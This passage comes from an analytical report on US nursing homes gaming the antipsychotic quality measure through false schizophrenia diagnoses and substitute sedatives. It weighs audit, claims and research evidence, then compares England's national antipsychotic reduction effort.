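Researchers looking for false diagnoses in national data need a source besides the homes' own assessments. Most have used Medicare claims, the bills that doctors, hospitals and pharmacies submit to Medicare. A doctor's bill names the condition treated, so a schizophrenia diagnosis is suspect if a home reports it but no doctor has billed for it in the past year or two.

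In a May 2021 report, HHS OIG compared nursing home assessments with claims for residents aged 65 and over in 2018. Nearly a third of the residents whose assessments listed schizophrenia had no claim for it. Many residents also had pharmacy claims for an antipsychotic that their homes had not reported. Either discrepancy could make a home's score look better than it should.

The 2022 report found that in 2015, the year CMS added the measure to the star rating, 6,465 residents had schizophrenia on their assessments but not in their claims for that year or the year before. By 2019 the number was 19,009. More than three quarters of these residents had a claim for an antipsychotic. One five-star home reported 36 residents with schizophrenia, but claims supported the diagnosis for 3.

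Most of the 19,009 residents with unsupported diagnoses must have lived outside the 99 homes where the auditors wrote that these diagnoses were concentrated. Those homes had the highest rates, with at least 20 percent of residents affected. If they were of ordinary size, with about 120 residents each, they had about 12,000 residents in total. Even if half of those residents had an unsupported diagnosis, about 13,000 of the 19,009 would have lived elsewhere, spread across thousands of homes with one or two each. Some of those 13,000 cases are probably clerical errors, or people with an old diagnosis that no doctor had recently needed to bill for.

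These numbers are too small to explain the national decline in antipsychotic use. Returning all the unsupported cases to the count in 2019 would have raised the published rate by only about one percentage point. The 2022 report provides a better check because it counts antipsychotic use from pharmacy claims and excludes nobody for a diagnosis. By that count, use among long-stay residents aged 65 and over fell from 31 percent in 2011 to 22 percent in 2019, and the published rate fell by about the same number of percentage points. A home cannot change the claims figure by diagnosing residents with schizophrenia, so most of the decline must have been real.

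### Which way the errors ran

Chen and Grabowski (2023), in *Nursing homes underreport antipsychotic use but overreport diagnoses qualifying for appropriate use*, compared nursing home residents' assessments with their claims for each quarter of 2018 and 2019. The sample, drawn from a random fifth of Medicare beneficiaries, included 238,778 older long-stay residents of 15,684 homes. Homes reported 87.8 percent of the antipsychotic use that appeared in pharmacy claims. Only 54.8 percent of the schizophrenia diagnoses that homes reported had a matching claim in the previous four quarters.

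The table shows the mismatches in both directions, calculated from the totals in the paper. Each unit is one resident in one quarter.

| | In both sources | Assessment only | Claims only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antipsychotic use | 186,005 | 30,380 | 25,740 |
| Schizophrenia | 51,615 | 42,660 | 8,835 |

Slightly fewer cases appeared only in the claims than only in the assessments. If homes had been hiding drug use, many more should have appeared only in the claims. So although homes did fail to report some drug use, the pattern looks more like ordinary error than concealment. The two sources can differ for many innocent reasons. The assessment covers only seven days, while a prescription may last a month or more. Experts whom Acumen consulted also pointed out that doctors give some antipsychotics for nausea, and that staff are often unsure which drugs count as antipsychotics.

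With schizophrenia, the mismatches favored the homes by nearly five to one. This imbalance is consistent with false diagnoses but doesn't prove them. A woman with long-standing schizophrenia may see doctors only about her heart for a year, so none of that year's claims mention schizophrenia. Chen and Grabowski also warned that records from private Medicare plans, which covered about a quarter of their sample, may be incomplete.

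The result also depends heavily on which diagnosis codes count as a match. Acumen repeated the comparison for 2021 and found that 8.3 percent of long-stay residents with reported schizophrenia had no matching claim. The auditors' earlier figure was close to 30 percent because they used a shorter list of codes, and Acumen got a similar result when it used that list. Schizoaffective disorder made up most of the additional matches. Acumen also accepted claims from the year after the assessment as well as the year before.

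Acumen's list is the fairer test of whether homes filled in the form correctly, since homes are supposed to include schizoaffective disorder on it. It is less reliable for judging whether residents were really ill, because a doctor who invents a diagnosis at a home's request may then bill Medicare for a visit under that diagnosis, creating a claim that supports the false entry. The number of false diagnoses could therefore be higher or lower than the number of unsupported ones.

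Even on the longer list, Acumen found 44 homes that were in both the top tenth for reported schizophrenia and the bottom tenth for matching claims. On average, these homes reported schizophrenia in 38.2 percent of residents, compared with 11.1 percent nationally, and claims supported only about half of their diagnoses. Most had poor staffing ratings, yet about four in five had at least four stars for the quality of long-stay care, the part of the rating that includes the antipsychotic measure.

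### Black residents

Shekinah Fashaw-Walters, a researcher at the University of Minnesota, and her colleagues found that among people with dementia, schizophrenia diagnoses rose by 1.7 percent in Black residents after the federal campaign began and fell by 1.7 percent in everyone else (Medical Xpress, 2021). The University of Minnesota School of Public Health's *Schizophrenia diagnosis rises among Black nursing home residents* suggested systemic racism as a possible explanation. A separate study of nearly 3 million residents with dementia, which HMP Global Learning Network describes, also found that schizophrenia codes became more common between 2011 and 2017. The researchers urged a review of policies that might reward inaccurate diagnosis and worsen racial disparities.

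Part of the difference may arise because Black residents are more likely to live in poor-quality homes, but that cannot explain all of it. Chen and Grabowski compared residents of the same home and found that the odds that the home reported an antipsychotic that appeared in claims were about 20 percent lower for Black residents than for white residents. In *Federal Nursing Home Policies on Antipsychotics had Similar Impacts by Race*, Shireman, Fashaw-Walters and colleagues found that the federal policies affected antipsychotic use itself in much the same way across racial and ethnic groups. If both findings are right, Black residents shared in the real decline but were also somewhat more likely to receive a doubtful diagnosis.

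### How homes added the diagnoses

Claims data cannot show why someone recorded a diagnosis. The best source on that is HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Inappropriately Diagnosed Residents with Schizophrenia* (2026), the companion to the auditors' brief on the misuse of the drugs. Both draw on the same 40 inspections, so neither can show how common these practices were.

One director of nursing told inspectors that her home routinely added schizophrenia to residents' records when its antipsychotic score was high. Another called it a bad practice but said, "It's just what we all know: schizophrenia will fix the Quality Measures." In one home, the reported score fell from more than 80 percent to 5 percent within a few years as staff systematically added the diagnoses. If that home had 100 residents and stopped no prescriptions, it would have needed to add a schizophrenia diagnosis for 79 of the 80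 residents on antipsychotics.

Some nursing homes set up alerts in their electronic records that flagged residents who were on an antipsychotic without a schizophrenia diagnosis and prompted nurses to add one. Others printed lists of names for the doctors. One nurse practitioner added schizophrenia to the records of dozens of residents in one day after receiving a call that the drugs were "triggering something."

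Staff at several homes also added schizophrenia to assessments they had already submitted. CMS lets homes correct mistakes in submitted assessments, and these homes told CMS that they were fixing typing or transcription errors. Inspectors concluded that the original assessments had been accurate and the corrections were false. In a single week, nurses at one home submitted corrections for at least five residents on antipsychotics, although there was no evidence that any clinician had diagnosed them with schizophrenia.

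Some of the instructions came from the owners. Staff described company seminars on adding the diagnoses and changing data that CMS already had. At two homes, company officials told staff to record schizophrenia for any resident on an antipsychotic who had a condition under a "schizophrenia umbrella," which covered more than 200 conditions, including alcoholism, epilepsy, coma, anxiety and attention deficit disorder. Company officials acknowledged that other homes in the chain were doing the same.

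Several people objected to corporate officials' orders to add schizophrenia diagnoses. "We knew the residents didn't have schizophrenia," one administrator said. At one home, the director of nursing, acting for the company, reportedly refused to sign assessments until staff added the diagnoses, even if they strongly objected. Staff at another home said that when they left the diagnosis out, a company official would make them go back and add it.

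Medical directors could have stopped this, but some made false diagnoses themselves. A new diagnosis of schizophrenia calls for a full psychiatric evaluation. One medical director diagnosed a 77-year-old without seeing the patient, and admitted he did so because he had already prescribed an antipsychotic. Another gave the diagnosis to justify an antipsychotic for a 91-year-old in hospice care. A third told a physician assistant to diagnose schizoaffective disorder in residents on antipsychotics, and the physician assistant did so even though he had concluded that they had dementia.

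The star rating was only one reason homes recorded false diagnoses. Staff also added diagnoses just before the pharmacist's monthly review, so the pharmacist would see an accepted reason for the drug. One medical director called schizoaffective disorder "a wastebasket diagnosis" that satisfied the pharmacy. Another admitted that he had changed diagnoses to keep inspectors from citing the home. These motives would exist without a published score, because the 1987 law already required an acceptable reason for each prescription. The score added another motive and gave company headquarters a number to watch.

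### What a false diagnosis did to residents

A schizophrenia diagnosis can hide another illness. A psychiatric physician assistant thought the symptoms of one 85-year-old with the diagnosis more likely came from a sudden change in health, but nobody had ordered the laboratory tests to check. Residents with dementia also missed dementia care, including non-drug care, because staff treated them as though they had schizophrenia. One woman was diagnosed with schizophrenia a month after she arrived. A psychiatrist who reviewed her case found no symptoms to support the diagnosis, and wrote that she did not need her antipsychotic and should have had non-drug care.

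Clinicians worried that the diagnosis would affect residents' later care. "That diagnosis follows them around forever," a psychiatric physician assistant said. A doctor at the next hospital might read the chart, attribute a new bout of confusion to schizophrenia and continue the antipsychotic. The concern is reasonable, but the auditors did not follow residents to see how often this happened. They did find contradictory records, including one in which a 71-year-old resident's doctor added schizophrenia to the chart several times while the psychiatrist kept noting that the resident did not have it.

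Families often learned of the diagnosis from inspectors. A relative who had gone to all of one man's appointments at the veterans' health service had never heard that he had schizoaffective disorder. A 78-year-old woman's court-appointed guardian didn't know about her diagnosis either, despite having a report on her due in court the next month. Failing to tell them was serious in itself, since relatives who had known a resident for 50 years could have said that she had never had schizophrenia.

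### A study that found little change

The best evidence against a widespread problem comes from a 2024 study in the Journal of the American Geriatrics Society by Theresa Shireman of Brown University and her colleagues. They examined residents with dementia who were new to long-term care in about 13,000 homes between 2009 and 2018, and checked whether they had an exclusion diagnosis before entering. This helps to distinguish a lifelong illness from a new diagnosis made for convenience.

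The share of residents with any of the three exclusion diagnoses rose from about 2.2 percent to a peak of 2.9 percent, according to the Brown University School of Public Health's *Brown Study Challenges Common Perceptions of Antipsychotic Use in Nursing Homes*. After the campaign began, the diagnoses became slightly more common in for-profit homes and slightly less common in nonprofit ones, but the share stayed below 4 percent in both. The 2015 change to the star rating, which gave homes their clearest incentive to cheat, had no significant effect on the share overall or in any subgroup.

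"Our main takeaway is that nursing homes did not resort to 'making up' diagnoses," Shireman told McKnight's Senior Living, a trade publication. She thinks most nurses and prescribers know about the boxed warning and avoid giving antipsychotics to people with dementia. Her study deserves a lot of weight because it covered most American homes, concentrated on the people for whom the drugs are most dangerous, and included several years before the campaign. If homes everywhere had begun giving schizophrenia diagnoses to new residents with dementia in 2015, the study should have found a jump in those diagnoses.

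### How the findings fit together

A practice confined to a few homes can leave the national average almost unchanged. Suppose 100 of the 13,000 homes gave false diagnoses to 40 percent of their residents with dementia and the rest gave none. The national share would rise by 0.3 percentage points, less than half the small rise that Shireman and her colleagues found. Shireman supports auditing only the outliers, and the inspections in the 2026 brief covered homes that CMS had some reason to examine.

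The studies also looked at different people. A home with a high score gains most by relabeling residents who are already on an antipsychotic, many of whom will have lived there for years. Shireman's study followed newcomers and left out residents without dementia, who made up about half of the long-stay population. Acumen reports that the share of all residents with schizophrenia on their assessments rose from 6.5 percent in 2012 to 11.4 percent in 2022, a far bigger change than in Shireman's group.

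Members of Acumen's expert panel also offered innocent explanations for that larger rise. They said that people with schizophrenia are living longer, that psychiatric units have closed and sent patients to nursing homes, and that more homes now specialize in mental illness. These are plausible, but Acumen noted that no panelist explained why the diagnosis had become more common in elderly residents who had not had it before. One panelist had seen administrators force staff to record schizophrenia and then hire a psychologist in another state to write notes confirming it. The panelist thought such cases were only part of the problem.

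Some disagreement remains even when the question is restricted to dementia, because other researchers found increases there too. *The Relationship Between Dementia, Race, and Schizophrenia Labeling in Nursing Homes* (Fashaw, Shireman and colleagues, 2020) reported that schizophrenia diagnoses on assessments rose by 12.3 percent between 2011 and 2015 among residents with dementia, compared with 9.3 percent among the others. These are relative increases, so if 2.2 percent of residents had the diagnosis at the start, the share would rise to about 2.5 percent. That is a smaller rise than the one in Shireman's later study, from 2.2 to 2.9 percent, which is a relative increase of almost a third.

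False diagnoses therefore greatly lowered the figures of some homes, though they had little effect on the national figure. A family choosing a home can still be misled, because a home's very low score could mean either excellent care or an invented diagnosis for nearly everyone on the drug.

### Audits and the new measure

CMS first tightened the rules for recording the diagnosis. Since July 2022, its resident assessment manual has required a detailed evaluation by a qualified practitioner before a home reports a new case of schizophrenia. The chart must also show persistent behaviors for six months before the antipsychotic began, which makes it harder to add a diagnosis to justify a drug the resident is already taking.

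The agency tested audits of schizophrenia diagnoses the same year and made them routine in early 2023. Auditors request records from a selected home and review them remotely. In the pilot, they found that some residents had never had a full psychiatric evaluation and that some behavior attributed to schizophrenia came from dementia. If a home fails, CMS cuts its rating for quality measures to one star, so a home that cheated to gain a star or two could end up with a lower rating than it started with. CMS added this penalty to its rating guide, *Design for Care Compare Nursing Home Five-Star Quality Rating System* (2023). McKnight's Senior Living reported that by 2024 some operators were complaining that they could not get out of the penalty.

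CMS has not published the results of individual audits. In the 2026 brief, HHS OIG asked it to publish them and to watch for homes that often "correct" old assessments and for chains in which several homes show the same pattern. HHS OIG also suggested heavier fines and better information for families. CMS neither agreed nor disagreed. It said its audits, a fine for falsifying assessments and its revised guidance already dealt with the problem, and asked HHS OIG to close all three recommendations. HHS OIG's website still listed them as open in August 2026. In 2022 HHS OIG had also repeated its request that CMS require a diagnosis on every Medicare drug claim, and CMS again refused.

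A more basic change came on January 28, 2026, when CMS stopped relying on the homes' word alone. CMS's *Updates to Nursing Home Care Compare* (2025) explains that the revised measure adds claims from Medicare and Medicaid and records from private Medicare plans. Two things changed for long-stay residents:

- A resident now counts as receiving an antipsychotic if the home reports the drug or if a pharmacy filled a prescription for it at any time in the quarter while the resident lived there.
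- Schizophrenia, Huntington's disease or Tourette's syndrome removes a resident only if the diagnosis appears both on a recent assessment and in claims.

For some residents, depending on their age and when they arrived, CMS looks at claims from before admission. In an example from AHCA (2026), the for-profit homes' association, CMS looks at claims from May 30, 2025, to May 30, 2026, for a resident admitted on June 1, 2026. A home has little influence over what doctors billed before the resident moved in.

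CMS expected the national rate to rise from 14.64 to 16.98 percent under the new definition. Part of that increase comes from counting prescriptions over a whole quarter instead of seven days, which would raise the rate even if every home had been honest, so the increase isn't an estimate of how many diagnoses were false. The new definition also breaks the series that began in 2011, so comparing the 2026 rate with earlier ones would wrongly suggest a sudden increase in prescribing. CMS awards points according to how each home ranks against the others, so homes did not lose stars simply because the national rate went up.

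Nursing home staff have some fair objections to the measure. Provider's *Understanding the Long Stay Antipsychotic Quality Measure* describes a resident with dementia whose home has managed her behavior without drugs. She goes to the hospital, where doctors start an antipsychotic, and returns two days later with a prescription. If the pharmacy fills it before the home can cancel it, the measure counts her for that quarter even if she never takes a tablet. A home that stops a drug in the first week of a quarter may have to wait until the next quarter for any credit.

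CMS has had to correct the new measure twice. The January figures wrongly counted some residents with a history of schizophrenia, and CMS planned to fix this in April, according to *CMS Updates Long Stay Antipsychotic Measure Calculation*, a notice from WHCA, a state nursing home association. AHCA/NCAL's *CMS Releases Updated Five-Star Quality Rating Program Technical User’s Guide* reports that CMS said the correction had no significant effect on scores. Incomplete data also left some people in hospice care, whom the new measure excludes, in the figures for the first quarter of 2026. They made up about 2 percent of the residents counted, according to AHCA/NCAL's *Hospice Exclusion Correction Announced for the Long-Stay Antipsychotic Measure*, and CMS scheduled the correction for October 28.

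The requirement for a claim will probably stop the crudest methods, such as a nurse ticking the box for schizophrenia with no doctor involved, but it is less of an obstacle where a doctor is willing to help. Provider advises homes to make sure doctors review diagnoses such as schizophrenia during visits, so that the diagnoses appear on claims. This is sensible record-keeping for a resident who really has the illness. But the medical director who diagnosed a 77-year-old without meeting the patient could also have put schizophrenia on a bill, and only someone who read the chart would have known there had been no evaluation.

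## The switch to sedatives that were not counted

A home can also lower its antipsychotic rate by switching residents to other sedating drugs. This requires no false diagnosis, and the measure CMS introduced in 2026 does not detect it. If a doctor switches a man from risperidone to valproate, the home has one fewer resident on an antipsychotic, but the man may be just as drowsy, and whatever upset him may still be there.

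Suspicion has fallen mainly on antiepileptics, epilepsy drugs that often cause sleepiness. They include valproate, which Abbott had sold to nursing homes as a way around the 1987 rules, and gabapentin, which the FDA has approved for seizures and for the nerve pain that can follow shingles. Winter, Kerns and colleagues (2024), in *Prescribing Trends and Associated Outcomes of Antiepileptic Drugs and Other Psychotropic Medications*, pointed out that antiepileptics were the only class of psychotropic drugs (those that act on the mind) that homes did not have to report on the resident assessment. CMS could therefore miss a switch to valproate even if it studied every home's assessments.

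### Which drugs rose

The auditors at HHS OIG used pharmacy claims instead. Between 2011 and 2019, antipsychotic use among older long-stay residents fell from 31 to 22 percent, while their antiepileptic use rose from 28 to 40 percent. The share on any psychotropic drug stayed at about 80 percent. Brian Whitley, who helped write the auditors' report, compared the problem to a balloon that bulges in one place when squeezed in another, according to AARP's *8 in 10 Nursing Home Residents Given Psychiatric Drugs, Report Finds*.

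The steady 80 percent is weaker evidence of substitution than it looks, because about half of residents take an antidepressant. A woman who comes off risperidone but stays on her antidepressant is still among the 80 percent, although nobody has replaced the risperidone. The figure would have moved little even if homes had stopped many antipsychotics without replacing them. The rise in antiepileptics suggests substitution more strongly, but it was 12 percentage points, against a fall of 9 points in antipsychotics, so some of it probably had another cause.

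Maust and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' National Partnership*, had already found this pattern in the Medicare records of 637,426 people in long-term care from 2009 to 2014. Use of mood stabilizers, which include valproate, was growing before the federal campaign began in 2012, then grew faster and reached 20.1 percent by the end of 2014. Use of the other psychotropic drugs they studied had been declining before the campaign. The results were similar for people with dementia alone.

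*Evaluation of Antipsychotic Reduction Efforts in Patients With Dementia* (Gerlach, Maust and colleagues, 2022) studied 35,742 veterans with dementia who had spent more than 30 days in nursing homes run by the Veterans Health Administration (VHA). The table shows the share receiving each type of drug at the start and end of the study.

| Type of drug | Fiscal year 2009 | Fiscal year 2018 |
|---|---|---|
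| Antipsychotics | 33.7% | 27.5% |
| Drugs for anxiety and sleep | 33.5% | 27.1% |
| Antiepileptics | 26.8% | 43.3% |
| Gabapentin alone | 11.1% | 23.5% |
| Antidepressants | 56.8% | 63.4% |
| Opioids | 32.6% | 41.2% |

The growth in antidepressant use included mirtazapine and trazodone, which are both sedating. Gavin's *Good news, bad news on risky medication use in nursing homes*, a University of Michigan article about the study, says that nursing home teams "switched" to other drugs. The study does not establish this, because the researchers calculated the share of veterans on each type of drug every quarter and did not report whether the people who stopped antipsychotics were the same people who started other drugs.

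### Valproate and gabapentin as treatments for agitation

The FDA has approved neither drug for agitation. *Off‐Label Initiation of Gabapentin and Valproic Acid Among Long‐Stay Nursing Home Residents* (Gerlach, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2018 Cochrane review, which found that valproate did not help agitation in dementia and that patients who took it had more sedation and stomach trouble and functioned worse. The trials in Abbott's own files were also disappointing. Valproate can also cause tremor, an unsteady walk and changes in thinking, and some research has linked it to deaths. Several antiepileptics carry boxed warnings of their own, for risks including liver failure.

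There is much less evidence on gabapentin for agitation. The Norwegian painkiller trial included pregabalin, a closely related drug, but few residents took it, and they took it for pain. Gabapentin can cause dizziness, drowsiness, poor coordination and falls. Combined with an opioid, it can also suppress breathing, and 44 percent of the nursing home residents who started gabapentin off-label in 2021 had taken an opioid in the previous year.

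A doctor who replaces risperidone with valproate therefore gives up a drug with a small average benefit for one with no demonstrated benefit.

### What the timing suggests

Maust and colleagues found that use of antiepileptic mood stabilizers grew faster after the campaign began, even though the decline in antipsychotic use slowed from 0.53 to 0.29 percentage points a quarter. If doctors had mainly been swapping antipsychotics for antiepileptics, antiepileptic use should have risen fastest when antipsychotic use was falling fastest.

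The veterans' data don't fit the idea of a switch much better. Antiepileptic use grew faster after the federal campaign began in 2012, at 0.38 points a quarter instead of 0.11, but antipsychotic use did not clearly start to fall until the VHA began its own program in December 2013. That program tracked prescriptions for antipsychotics and for benzodiazepines, sedatives such as Valium. Antiepileptic use kept growing at the same pace after the program started.

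The substitution theory could still be right if the early reductions were the easy ones. After the FDA's warnings, doctors may first have stopped antipsychotics in residents who needed nothing in their place. Residents still on the drugs after 2012 would have been harder to manage, and a doctor under pressure to stop would have been more tempted to try valproate. This is plausible, but the effect in the national data was modest. If the earlier trend would otherwise have continued, the faster growth after 2012 added about 0.14 points a quarter, or roughly 1.5 points by the end of 2014.

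### Pain and other reasons for the increase

Gabapentin probably accounts for most of the growth in antiepileptic use among veterans. Its use rose by 12.4 percentage points, about three quarters of the total increase if few veterans took more than one antiepileptic. American doctors were prescribing more gabapentin to patients of all kinds in these years, often for pain and partly to avoid opioids.

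Molly Candon of the University of Pennsylvania and her colleagues studied more than 970,000 long-stay residents with dementia from 2015 to 2019. Residents with disruptive behavior were more likely to receive valproate, while those who reported pain were more likely to receive gabapentin, according to Medical Xpress' *Trends in antiepileptic, antipsychotic, and opioid prescribing to nursing home residents* (2022). Antiepileptic use in this group rose only from 29.5 to 31 percent, McKnight's reported, although the antipsychotic measure had recently entered the star rating. Candon still thought antiepileptics were "flying under the radar," because the evidence that they help with behavior or most kinds of pain is weak.

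Gerlach, Zhang and colleagues found a similar division among residents who started the drugs in 2021. They used each resident's recorded diagnoses to judge whether the prescription was off-label.

| | Gabapentin | Valproate |
|---|---|---|
| Residents starting the drug | 40,808 | 29,585 |
| Started it off-label | 85% | 65% |
| Of those who started off-label: | | |
| Had dementia | 52% | 91% |
| Had recorded disruptive behavior | 7% | 29% |
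| Had a pain diagnosis | 98% | 94% |

Doctors do not seem to have used gabapentin mainly for agitation, since nearly half of the people who started it off-label did not have dementia and few had disruptive behavior. A pain diagnosis is weak evidence of why a doctor chose either gabapentin or valproate, because almost everyone who started valproate also had one.

Valproate is the much more likely substitute for an antipsychotic, but most residents who started it off-label had no recorded disruptive behavior. Some may have had symptoms that staff did not record, or that occurred outside the seven days each assessment covers. Others may have received a sedating drug without good reason. About 40 percent had taken an antipsychotic in the previous year, so valproate could have replaced it or been added to it. For the rest, a doctor may have chosen valproate to avoid starting an antipsychotic.

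About 17,400 of those who started valproate off-label in 2021 had dementia. If each stayed on it for two years, about 35,000 would be taking it at any one time. The true number could be higher, because the study left out people who were already on valproate when they became long-stay residents. But the published antipsychotic rate fell by the equivalent of roughly 100,000 people, and some residents already took valproate for agitation before 2012. Valproate therefore probably replaced a minority of the antipsychotics that homes stopped or never started.

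Opioid use is harder to interpret. It rose among veterans until 2013, then fell from 48 to 41 percent while antipsychotic use was also falling. If opioids were replacing antipsychotics, their use should have risen, but the VHA had begun a separate effort to limit opioids that year. Diagnoses of chronic pain also became more common, rising from 64 percent of veterans in the first part of the study to 73 percent in the last. The VHA publishes the share of each home's residents who report moderate or severe pain, which gave its homes a further reason to treat it.

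If an opioid relieved pain that was causing a resident's agitation, the substitution was good care. But a doctor could also use an opioid just to make a resident sleepy, and the two prescriptions would look the same in the data.

Some of the growth may also have little to do with dementia. *Ten-Year Trends in Psychotropic Prescribing and Polypharmacy in Australian General Practice Patients* compared people aged 85 and over with and without dementia from 2011 to 2020. In those with dementia, antipsychotic use fell from 19.8 to 12.8 percent, while antiepileptic, opioid and antidepressant use each rose by 2 or 3 percentage points. The share taking several psychotropic drugs at once stayed at about 25 percent in this group but rose from 13 to 18 percent in people without dementia, for whom doctors had no antipsychotic rate to keep down.

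### Studies with a comparison group

Three studies test substitution more directly. In *Drug Substitution as a Potential Unintended Consequence of Antipsychotic Deprescribing*, Kirkham, Harris and colleagues (2025) identified 26,092 care home residents with dementia in Ontario who had taken an antipsychotic for at least six months without an accepted reason. They matched the 5,854 who stopped with similar residents who continued. Over the next six months, those who stopped started another psychotropic drug at a rate 10 percent lower than those who continued, with a margin of error from 30 percent lower to 15 percent higher.

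This is good evidence that doctors did not routinely replace the drugs they stopped. But doctors may have stopped them in residents who were already calm, and the residents who stayed on them may have needed extra drugs because they were more agitated. The study also could not detect cases in which a doctor gave valproate to a newly agitated resident and never tried an antipsychotic.

*Physician Antipsychotic Overprescribing Letters and Cognitive, Behavioral, and Physical Health Outcomes* (Harnisch, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial. In 2015 CMS picked the 5,055 primary care doctors who prescribed the most quetiapine and sent a random half of them three letters warning that Medicare was reviewing their prescribing. The other half received letters about an unrelated rule. Among patients with dementia, the warnings cut quetiapine use by 7 percent in nursing homes and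 by 15 percent elsewhere. The researchers found no significant increase in the use of other antipsychotics, antidepressants, mood stabilizers or gabapentin-type drugs, and no detectable increase in agitation among nursing home residents.

The nursing home result is weak evidence against substitution because so few residents came off quetiapine. The share receiving it fell by 0.6 percentage points, and the margin of error for other psychiatric drugs allows a rise of the same size. The evidence is stronger for people outside nursing homes, where the share on quetiapine fell by 1.6 points and the share on another psychiatric drug could plausibly have risen by no more than 0.5 points.

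A letter about one drug also creates a different pressure from a public score. A doctor could satisfy Medicare's letter by switching a patient from quetiapine to another antipsychotic, but that would not improve the nursing home's rating.

*The effects of antipsychotic quality reporting on antipsychotic and psychoactive medication use* (2015) compared homes whose antipsychotic rates CMS began to publish in July 2012 with homes that were not subject to publication. Antipsychotic use fell more in the first group (1.94 points, compared with 1.40), but use of sleeping pills fell less (0.60 points, compared with 1.21). The two differences are similar in size, which is consistent with some homes keeping residents on sleeping pills to make up for fewer antipsychotics. However, the two groups may have differed in other ways, and the study did not report on antiepileptics.

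Together, these studies make wholesale substitution unlikely. Some doctors probably prescribed valproate when they would once have prescribed an antipsychotic, but there is too little evidence to say how many.

### What a better test would need

A convincing study would follow individual residents from admission, including those who never took an antipsychotic, and record why a doctor prescribed each drug. It would compare homes under pressure to reduce antipsychotics with similar homes that were not. It would also measure how sedated and distressed residents were.

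Winter and colleagues are doing part of this. They plan to link individual residents' assessments, prescriptions and hospital visits from 2009 to 2021, and to survey nursing home prescribers about their reasons. The project is due to finish by June 2027. It should show whether residents on antiepileptics fall, go to the hospital or die more often, but a fair comparison group will be hard to find, as it was in earlier studies of the campaign.

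*Trends in Falls and Medicine Use in Australian Long‐Term Care, 2014–2022* tracked the use of antipsychotics and of drugs for anxiety and sleep, along with the share of residents with a high sedative load, a measure that combines the sedating drugs each person takes. All three fell over the period, in residents with and without dementia. Measuring sedative load is a better way to count, because a home would have much less to gain from replacing one sedative with another if its score depended on the total.

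CMS already tells inspectors that the use of other psychotropic drugs should not rise as antipsychotic use falls unless residents have a medical need for them. In 2022 it agreed to evaluate psychotropic use in nursing homes more broadly, as HHS OIG had recommended. Gerlach, Zhang and colleagues report that CMS is now expanding its monitoring of antiepileptics.

### The one-in-four estimate

Rau cites an estimate that one in four Medicare beneficiaries with dementia receives a potentially inappropriate brain-altering drug. It comes from a study by Annie Yang, John Mafi and colleagues, published in JAMA in January 2026. They linked Medicare claims from 2013 to 2021 to a national survey of about 4,800 older Americans, according to NIH's *People with dementia prescribed risky drugs* (2026). The estimate therefore covers people living at home as well as those in nursing homes, and is not a nursing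 home rate. Among participants with normal cognition, 17 percent received such a drug.

The researchers counted five kinds of drugs: antipsychotics, benzodiazepines, other sleeping pills, barbiturates and certain antidepressants that can cause confusion. They left out valproate, gabapentin and opioids, so the study cannot show whether doctors switched to them, and the share of people with dementia on any sedating drug must be higher than one in four.

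In another respect, the estimate may overstate the problem, because "potentially inappropriate" describes the type of drug, and some of these patients had a good reason to take it. Among all beneficiaries on such drugs in 2021, more than two thirds had no documented reason, but UCLA Health's *One in four older Americans with dementia prescribed risky brain-altering drugs* acknowledges that the records may have missed symptoms such as agitation.

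Over the study period, the share of Medicare beneficiaries on any of the five kinds of drugs fell from about 20 to 16 percent, mostly because doctors prescribed fewer benzodiazepines and sleeping pills. Antipsychotic use rose from 2.6 to 3.6 percent. Most beneficiaries live outside nursing homes, and no star rating depends on how many of those people take an antipsychotic.

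## How England and Australia tried to cut prescribing

England and Australia also tried to reduce antipsychotic use among people with dementia, but they used different methods from the United States. England adopted a national target in 2009. Australia opened a public inquiry in 2018 and then passed a law on consent. Comparing the three countries gives some idea of how much of the American decline was due to publishing a rate for every home.

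### The Banerjee review

The British health department asked Sube Banerjee, a professor of mental health at King's College London, to examine how doctors were using the drugs. In his October 2009 report, *The use of antipsychotic medication for people with dementia*, he estimated that the National Health Service (NHS) was giving antipsychotics to 180,000 people with dementia. Nobody had a national count, so he relied on surveys with different results. In one, about 20 percent of prescriptions for people diagnosed with dementia included an antipsychotic. In another, covering 12 nursing homes, 48 percent of residents with dementia were on one. Banerjee estimated that up to a quarter of the 700,000 people with dementia in the United Kingdom were taking an antipsychotic.

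He took the drugs' effects from trials lasting about 12 weeks. The table shows those effects scaled up to 180,000 people, beside the totals he published.

| Effect of the drugs | Extra cases per 1,000 people treated | Extra cases per 180,000 | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear improvement in behavior | 91 to 200 | 16,380 to 36,000 | Up to 36,000 |
| Death | 10 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Stroke or similar event | 18 | 3,240 | 1,620 |

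The estimate of 36,000 people helped is the top of the range, and the true number could be less than half that. Banerjee wrote that about half of the 1,620 strokes might be severe, but his own rate gives 3,240 strokes in total, so 1,620 is probably the number of severe ones.

The totals are also based on each person taking the drug for only 6 to 12 weeks a year. But with 180,000 people on the drugs at any one time, that would mean about 780,000 twelve-week courses a year, more than one for every person with dementia in the country. Most courses must have been much longer, so the drugs probably caused more than 1,800 deaths a year, unless nearly all the danger comes in the first weeks. Banerjee accepted that longer treatment might cause more deaths. He calculated from the small DART-AD trial that there could be as many as 167 extra deaths per 1,000 people over two years.

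He thought prescribing could safely fall by two-thirds within three years. Doctors would review half of their patients in the first year and the rest in the second. He warned against a ban or a sudden mass withdrawal, which could leave people more distressed. Family doctors wrote most of the prescriptions and had little training in dementia, so he mainly recommended that specialist teams support them in care homes. He also asked for a national audit, and suggested that the care regulator consider using prescribing rates as a sign of a home's quality.

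### What happened to English prescribing

The government announced an action plan that November and pledged to cut antipsychotic prescribing by two thirds, according to King's College London's *Action on antipsychotic drugs and dementia* (2009). A later campaign, described in Dementia Partnerships' *The Right Prescription*, aimed to have doctors review every patient on the drugs by the end of March 2012.

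The audit covered 3,800 family doctors' practices and nearly 197,000 people with dementia. It found that the prescribing rate fell by 52 percent between 2008 and 2011, according to Pulse, a magazine for family doctors. That was a large drop, though short of two thirds. However, participation was voluntary, and only about half of practices took part.

Some of the drop may reflect more diagnoses. The rate is the share of diagnosed patients who receive an antipsychotic, and Banerjee had reported that up to two thirds of people with dementia had no diagnosis. Suppose a practice has 50 diagnosed patients and 10 of them take an antipsychotic, a rate of 20 percent. If it then diagnoses 50 more people with mild dementia who don't need the drug, the rate falls to 10 percent even if nobody stops taking it. Among newly diagnosed patients, the share who received an antipsychotic within a year fell from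 14.25 percent in 2006 to 4.46 percent in 2011. Dementia Partnerships' *Audit of antipsychotic prescribing for dementia* took this as a sign that doctors were diagnosing dementia much earlier.

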